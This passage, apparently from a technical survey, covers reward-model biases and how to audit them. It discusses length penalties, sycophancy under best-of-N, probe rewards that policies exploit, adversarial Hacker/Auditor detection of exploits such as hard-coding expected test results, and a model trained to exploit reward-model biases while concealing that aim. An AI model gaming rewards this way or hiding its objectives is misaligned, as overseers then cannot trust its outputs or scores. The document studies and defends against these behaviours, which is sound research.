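The covariances come from the policy's own answers, which a fixed test set doesn't contain. The paper proves that one reward model, with the same correction and the same results on a fixed test set, can lead to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting model. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. The paper also proves that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to tell these outcomes apart. This second result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it requires a measure of true quality and a complete list of the relevant cues.

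The researchers tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
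| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, the policy became slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions. The paper presents this as harmful substitution. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the accuracy that remained runs from 29% to 52%. With the smaller penalty, the intervals for accuracy and confidence overlap those for no penalty.

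The experiment is also a weak test of correcting a length bias, because there was little bias to correct. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although the limit of 256 tokens per answer may have kept them from growing more. The larger penalty made answers shorter on average than they were before training. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can cause other problems, but not that removing a real length bias would cause them too.

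Other evidence on substitution is mixed. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average. In the training experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change agreement with the user, although this difference in length might lead one to expect an increase. Shinoda and colleagues found that one policy used more exclamation marks when its training pairs came from GRM with a length penalty (0.66 per answer, against 0.50 without), but the same penalty had no such effect with FsfairX.

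*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published corrections and finds that none reports enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two failures found in the paper's own retests.

### When selection increases agreement

Agreement with the user was one of the cues that linear removal handled worst. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes it more common. For best-of-N selection on a prompt that contains a false claim,

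change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. U is the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than that answer. Raising U to the power N − 1 puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers as N grows.

Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the claim, and agreeing answers make up 60% of the top half of the scores and 40% of the bottom half. The highest-scoring of N answers comes from the bottom half only if all N do, so the agreement rate is 0.6 − 0.2 × 2^(−N). It rises from 50% with one answer to 55% with two and approaches 60% as N grows. This trend can reverse if the highest-scoring answers differ from the rest of the top half. If the top 1% of answers were all corrections, best-of-500 would pick a correction more than 99% of the time.

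Shapira and colleagues measured this tilt in real reward models using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 giving the facts. Three public reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

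They then applied best-of-N to a policy that had received no such instructions. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less common on prompts with the opposite tilt. The formula makes this result likely, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The experiment also shows that a tilt measured on instructed answers carries over to the answers a policy normally writes.

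Most prompts had the opposite tilt, so the result does not show that best-of-N increases sycophancy overall. The result may also partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably made answers more encouraging and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim, just large enough to keep agreement at the starting policy's rate. This requires an automatic detector of agreement, such as a linear probe. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting such a signal from the reward. They also warn that a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

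### A probe as the training reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report for a Stanford course, describes an experiment in which a probe supplied the whole reward. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters had to combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The students first trained the model with rewards from a program that checks the equation. They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. On new problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.98, and using it to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

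Next, they trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's output as the only reward. The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checking program's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The share of responses whose first equation was correct fell even more, from 55.0% to 23.6%, because the program gives 0.1 for a readable but wrong equation.

In a second run, from an earlier version of the model, the students counted seven stylistic features, such as the phrases "step by step" and "therefore". After training on the checking program, 15% of responses had at least three of these features, and the number of features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After training on the probe, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. The policy had learned a style that was correlated with correct answers when the students built the probe.

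This evidence is limited to one small model, with one probe-reward run from each of two starting points. The setup was also easier to exploit than ordinary RLHF. The probe read the hidden states of a copy of the policy, which the students refreshed during training, so the policy could change both its text and the states the probe read. A standard reward model has its own fixed network, so the policy can change only the text.

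### Why a probe can fail on high-scoring text

A probe can be nearly perfect on ordinary answers and still overrate a few unusual ones. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and score 5. The other half are wrong, and nearly all of them score 0, but one in every 1,000 answers is a wrong one that contains a pattern the probe overrates, and it scores 10. The probe still ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 99.8% of the time.

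Best-of-16 would select an overrated answer 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. In RLHF, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), so overrated answers would make up 23% of its output with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.5. The same probe can therefore improve selection among 16 answers and ruin a policy trained to maximize its score, which is what the students observed.

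Ordinary test data would hardly reveal the problem, since 1,000 answers would contain about one overrated example. Training data have the same gap because they constrain w·h only for the hidden states of typical answers. A linear head keeps raising the score as a policy moves further along w, whether or not anyone has judged answers of that kind. Optimization can also break the relationship that gave a cue its weight, as happened when every response adopted the same style.

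### When a cue carries real information

Despite these failures, removing every cue completely can lower quality. Some of the correlation between length and reward, for example, exists because longer answers can be more thorough. The formula for the change in quality shows that if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, taking length out of the reward lowers quality.

In the earlier example where judges ignored length, the optimal head ranked answers by length and so found the better one 80% of the time. Without length, it would have to rely on the hidden states' weaker signal of quality and would be right 75% of the time. But if a policy learned to pad its answers until length was unrelated to quality, ranking by length would be right only half the time.

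The right amount of a cue to remove therefore depends on how strongly developers will optimize against the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends subtracting different fractions of a correction and measuring the quality of the resulting policies. If a partial correction improves quality and the full one lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If even small corrections lower quality, the cue carried information that the rest of the reward lacked.

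## Auditing a reward model from the inside

An audit of a reward model aims to determine which properties of an answer raise its score, by how much, and whether the developer would endorse those effects. Measuring the network can't settle the last question, which requires a judgment about the task. For example, a developer may want safety warnings to raise the score of medical advice but not of recipes. The Bradley-Terry formula converts score differences into predicted choice rates. If a cue adds 2 points, the model predicts that judges would choose the version with the cue 88% of the time.

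A reward model can give two answers the same score for different reasons, and an auditor who sees only the scores has to infer those reasons by comparing the texts. Hidden states might make this easier if they still distinguish answers with the same score.

### Training a network to find exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained two networks against each other while keeping the reward model fixed. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring answers. The Auditor is a nonlinear classifier that reads the hidden state that feeds the reward head and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when this probability is low, which pushes it toward exploits that are hard to detect.

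The Auditor's positive examples are preferred answers from the training data that also pass a task-specific check. Its negative examples come from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the researchers select the suspicious ones using the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one:

u = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

For a Hacker answer with hidden state h and score r, they compute

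C = u·(h − h⁻) / ‖h − h⁻‖, G = max(0, (r − r⁺) / |r⁺ − r⁻|), S = (1 − C)G.

C measures how closely the answer follows the preference direction, and G measures how far the answer's score exceeds the preferred answer's. S is large when an answer scores very high without following that direction.

Suppose the head vector is (1, 1), the rejected answer is at (0, 0) and the preferred one is at (2, 0), so they score 0 and 2. Two Hacker answers at (4, 1) and (1, 4) both score 5, which gives each a G of 1.5. Their C values are 0.97 and 0.24, so S is 0.04 for the first and 1.14 for the second, and only the second would become a negative example.

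This rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the preferred answer won because it was clearer, a new answer that is better because it is more accurate may also leave the preference direction. A cue that judges favor is part of h⁺ − h⁻, so an answer that overuses it can look genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from the preference data.

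The audit tested agreement with the user, length, and code gaming, which includes writing the expected test results directly into a program. The table gives the number of answers that scored above 0.85.

| Exploit | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 32 | 74 |
| Length | 10 | 109 |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 |

Genuine answers and exploits have overlapping scores, but the preference direction u separates them. The evidence for code gaming is weak because it rests on two genuine answers. The separation may also be partly circular, because if the genuine answers are the preferred ones that define u, their alignment with u is 1 by construction.

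Other results show that the direction is only a small part of what the Auditor detects. Used alone, it has an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the Auditor. On a test set built so that genuine answers had low alignment and exploits had high alignment, the direction's AUC fell to 0.43, while the Auditor's fell only to 0.79.

A further comparison used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with similar scores. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, so much of the difference can be detected without the hidden states. The genuine answers came from the preference data and the exploits from a policy, so the Auditor may partly be detecting where an answer came from. Testing it on good answers from the Hacker's starting model would show how much this affects the results.

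### What gating the reward achieves

To use the Auditor in RLHF, Beigi and colleagues multiply each score by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and a suspicious answer with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive for this to work. If the suspicious answer had a raw Bradley-Terry score of −4, the multiplication would raise it to −0.18 and reward the exploit.

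The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The weak Auditor, trained on randomly chosen negative examples, had an average AUC of only 0.58.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | Gate, weak Auditor | Gate, full Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 49.2 | 36.4 |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 238 | 157 |
| Code gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 39.6 | 18.4 |

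The full Auditor removes most of the exploitation and only slightly lowers helpfulness, which was 78.6, against 79.2 with ordinary RLHF. The share of programs passing hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the weak Auditor, which barely detects exploits, reduces exploitation roughly half as much. Some of the reduction may come from smaller scores, which act like a stronger penalty in RLHF. To isolate the benefit of detection, researchers would need to compare the gate with one that shrinks all scores equally.

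The reported error rates also seem too low for the reported AUC. For agreement, the Auditor misclassified 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. Among pairs with one answer from each group, it therefore classifies both answers correctly in 0.932 × 0.914 = 85% of cases, and it must rank those pairs correctly too. Its AUC should be at least 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82. The error rates probably come from an easier set of examples.

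### Exploits the Auditor was not trained on

Detection transfers well between agreement and length. An Auditor trained on one detects the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming is weaker, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62.

Gating follows a similar pattern. Ordinary RLHF produced answers of 347 tokens, 72.4% sycophancy and 61.3% code gaming. The Auditor trained on agreement reduced length to 178 tokens, and the one trained on length reduced sycophancy to 42.1%. The Auditor trained on agreement also reduced code gaming to 48.2%, but its AUC for code gaming was 0.58, the same as the weak Auditor's average, so the reduction is poor evidence that it detects code gaming. The Auditor trained on code gaming itself reduced the rate to 19.6%.

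Exploits can generalize more easily than the ability to detect them. A Hacker trained only on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. An Auditor trained on known exploits can therefore help monitor similar ones, but a low alarm rate is weak evidence that new kinds are absent.

### Audits that need only text and scores

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for cues without using hidden states. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests properties that might raise the score. Other language models rewrite answers into versions with and without each property. The search keeps and varies the properties that raise the reward model's score most and that a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favors least.

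The researchers applied the method to the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Across 20 topics, 17 candidates reached the final test on unseen prompts, and 10 had significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. For questions about made-up events, the search suggested that the model rewards quotations attributed to an official. The researchers then tested a broader version of this cue by adding plausible invented details to responses. The details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point increase corresponds to a 93% chance that people would prefer the response with the invented details.

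Strangely, extra spaces between words often, but not always, raised the score. Lists raised the score on how-to questions but not on a broad mixture of prompts. An audit that averages over all prompts could miss such effects.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a particular reward model prefers one answer to another. This model suggests a behavior, such as restating the question. A second language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation counts as successful if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. *RewardExplainer* then uses DPO to make successful explanations more likely.

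For three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of suggestions would pass by chance. The explanations are a useful source of candidates, but more than half of the suggestions fail at least one test.

Testing in both directions also helps separate the effect of a behavior from the effect of rewriting. In one example, adding solution steps to one answer raised its score by 1.31 points, and removing them from the other lowered its score by 3.59. Suppose the steps add c points to either answer's score and rewriting changes any score by a. Then a + c = 1.31 and a − c = −3.59, so c is 2.45 and a is −1.14. The calculation doesn't correct for edits that also change something else. In another example, adding "According to the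 statement" to the answer "FM system" also changed "system" to "systems", which fits the question better.

He and colleagues identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, namely padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They then trained three reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these cues. FsfairX's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, but training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%. On a second bias benchmark, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary data. This larger gap is better evidence that the discovered cues mattered.

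### Finding shortcuts in the preference data

Auditors can also look for cues before scoring any answers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write possible shortcuts as short programs, such as one that checks whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. It keeps the programs that predict the label in one part of the data and again in another.

On RewardBench 2, the method found that length and formatting predicted the rejected answer in the focus category, and a teacherly opening predicted the label in mathematics. In the safety category, apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. This corresponds to a weight of ln 161 = 5.08 in an ordinary logistic regression on that feature alone. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so the correlation doesn't show a flaw. RewardBench 2 is also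 a test set, so the result shows which shortcuts could earn a high score on it, not which ones reward models learned from their training data.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model relies on these cues. Their work on text classifiers shows that this check is necessary, because a model may not use every shortcut in a dataset. Of ten shortcuts found in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. Neither relied on one shortcut with an odds ratio of about 10. The method misses cues that are hard to express as a rule, including tone and style. It found nothing in the category on precise instructions, which could mean that the category has no shortcuts or that a simple program cannot detect them.

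### Tests with planted biases

An audit method is easier to evaluate when researchers know which bias it should find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions. These are ordinary language models, not reward models. Each has one of three biases: toward low doses for Asian patients, a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, or aggressive treatment for young patients.

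Another language model investigated each model by asking it questions, with or without a tool for looking inside it. One tool lists words associated with the hidden states, another lists active autoencoder features, and a third adds a direction meant to make the model more honest. A judge rated the investigator's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The racial bias was easiest to recover and the age bias hardest. All three tools helped with race, but the honesty direction lowered the average rating for age by 0.21 points. In one case, it caused the model to mention lithium, a drug the patient had not received. The investigator followed this false lead and never tested age, and its rating fell from 3.11 to 1.00. Internal tools can therefore make an audit worse by leading the investigator to a convincing but wrong hypothesis.

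The biased models' written reasoning explains much of why some biases were easier to audit than others. The reasoning mentioned race in 79% of the relevant cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%, and models whose reasoning mentioned the bias more often were easier to audit by questioning alone. A scalar reward model writes no reasoning, so auditors lose this evidence. However, they can measure exactly how any edit changes the score, which may make matched pairs more effective than questioning a language model.

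Tests on rewards with known biases are simpler. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy added or subtracted points whenever an answer began with a word such as "Sure", had section headings or had a list, then checked whether their method suggested the right cue. It often did, even with a lot of random noise in the scores, but it did worse when nearly all or very few answers had the cue. Each condition had only ten trials. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds a bonus when a second judge detects a chosen feature. Such bonuses are added outside the network that produces the original score, so they cannot test whether internal tools would find a bias in the hidden states.

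A learned bias is closer to the real problem. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model that had learned to favor the word "AI" and found that the model scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of 1,000 matched pairs. An experiment that repeated this kind of training with other cues, and gave only some auditors access to hidden states, would show what internal access adds. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model trained to exploit reward-model biases while concealing this objective. Auditing that model is a different task, because investigators look for the exploitation in a policy and not for the bias in a reward model.

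### An audit step by step

The next table combines these methods into one procedure.

| Step | Finding that would count against the reward model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose cues | None yet, because correlation doesn't show use | Preference data or scored answers, and weights for listing features |
| 2. Build matched pairs | None yet, because this step tests the edits | Text and independent readers |
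| 3. Measure score changes | An unendorsed cue raises scores, or makes wrong answers beat right ones | Scores |
| 4. Locate directions | The cue's direction accounts for much of the score change | Hidden states and the head |
| 5. Intervene | Removing the direction shrinks the cue's effect more than removing random directions does | Ability to edit activations |
| 6. Test new prompts and best-of-N | The cue becomes more common as N grows while quality stalls or falls | Scores, a policy and independent judges |
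| 7. Report failures | An unendorsed effect survives the attempted repair | Records of every test |

In the first step, auditors should combine several sources of candidate cues, because each source misses different ones. Programs like those in *UNMASK* find countable patterns. A trained Hacker can find answers that ordinary sampling rarely produces. Features that align strongly and positively with the head vector are also candidates.

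It helps to have the same language model rewrite both versions in each matched pair, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy do, so that the effect of rewriting largely cancels. They also use three rewriters from different companies. Readers who don't know the scores should then check whether the versions differ in anything else.

The third step needs enough pairs to make a null result informative. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, 200 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points. Finding no effect would then rule out a large bonus but not one of 0.2 points. Auditors should also compare the cue's effect with the effect of correctness on the same prompts. A half-point bonus for confidence is more serious if correct answers typically outscore incorrect ones by 0.3 points than if they do so by 5.

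In steps four and five, auditors test how the cue affects the score. Attribution alone is not enough, because it may not predict the effect of an intervention. If the matched pairs show an effect, failing to find a direction for the cue doesn't mean the score is unaffected by it. Auditors should also check what else the intervention changes, such as how the model ranks answers that don't contain the cue.

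A repair that works on the original pairs may fail on new topics or wording, so step six uses fresh prompts. Best-of-N shows whether the cue matters among answers a policy actually writes. Auditors should also measure the other known cues, because correcting one can make another more common. If the developer plans to use the scores for RLHF, a short training run is a stronger test than best-of-16.

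The final report should state how many cues were tested and include those that had no effect. If 100 cues have no effect, about five will still appear to matter by chance at a 5% significance threshold. Repeating an open-ended audit creates a similar problem. *Distill to Detect* (2026) found that an automated auditor reported a bias toward nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, although nobody had planted one. If sessions were independent, ten sessions would produce at least one such report 94% of the time. The paper therefore measures how often separate sessions find the same preference.

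### Cues nobody has listed

Matched pairs can test only cues that someone has proposed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy discovered the preference for extra spaces partly by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typo. Their search began with spelling errors, which lowered the score, then moved to repeated words, which lowered it further, and then to extra spaces. If a cue occurs in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 64 answers has only a 6% chance of containing it.

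Autoencoder features don't yet solve this problem. One of the two researchers who wrote *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* doubted that the method, as implemented, would find all the spurious features in a large dataset. Early attempts by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy to find undesirable features that raise the score were less successful than their text-based search.

Auditors can at least look for signs that their list of cues is incomplete. They can collect the highest-scoring answers from a large sample or a trained Hacker, and pair each with a lower-scoring answer that matches it on every known cue. If independent judges prefer the lower-scoring answers, a cue missing from the list is probably raising the scores. Reading the high-scoring answers may suggest what it is.

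### Closed models

An outsider who can submit answers and see scores can complete the first three steps and the sixth. Those steps are enough to show that a reward model favors invented details or confident wrong answers. Finding out how the model represents the cue, or trying to remove the cue at the head, requires access to hidden states. So does running a monitor like the Auditor, which Beigi and colleagues designed for developers who control the reward model.

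If the developer doesn't provide scores, outsiders can study only the finished policy. A policy that often expresses confidence may have learned to do so from the reward model, from pretraining, or from examples of good answers. The reward model may also favor a cue that the policy never learns, because the starting model almost never writes answers containing it.

### Correct scores for the wrong reasons

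Most automated searches look for disagreement between the reward model and a judge. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy count a property as a bias only if the reward model scores responses higher for having it and the judge prefers responses without it. A search like this will miss a cue that usually goes with good answers.

Suppose a reward model gives a correct solution 5 points if it shows steps and 1 point if it doesn't, and gives a wrong solution 4.5 points with steps and 0.5 without. Being correct adds 0.5 points, and showing steps adds 4. If correct solutions in the test data always show steps and wrong ones never do, the model ranks every pair correctly, but it will score a wrong solution with steps 3.5 points higher than a correct one without them.

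A possible example comes from RM-Mistral-7B, which He et al. used to score two wrong solutions to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose answer is v = −1. One solution worked in steps but simplified the equation wrongly, reached v = 24 and scored 4.81. The other stated v = 4 with 95% confidence, showed no steps and scored 2.39. Since both are wrong, the ranking itself is not an error, but the explainer's edits showed that the steps raised the score. A developer might endorse a general preference for showing steps and still object to rewarding steps that contain an error.

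To detect this, auditors need correct and wrong solutions, each with and without steps. They can then measure how much correctness raises the score when the presentation stays the same. They can also remove the direction for visible steps from the hidden states. If the model can no longer distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones, the two properties share that direction. If it still can, the developer may be able to reduce the bonus for steps without losing the preference for correct answers.
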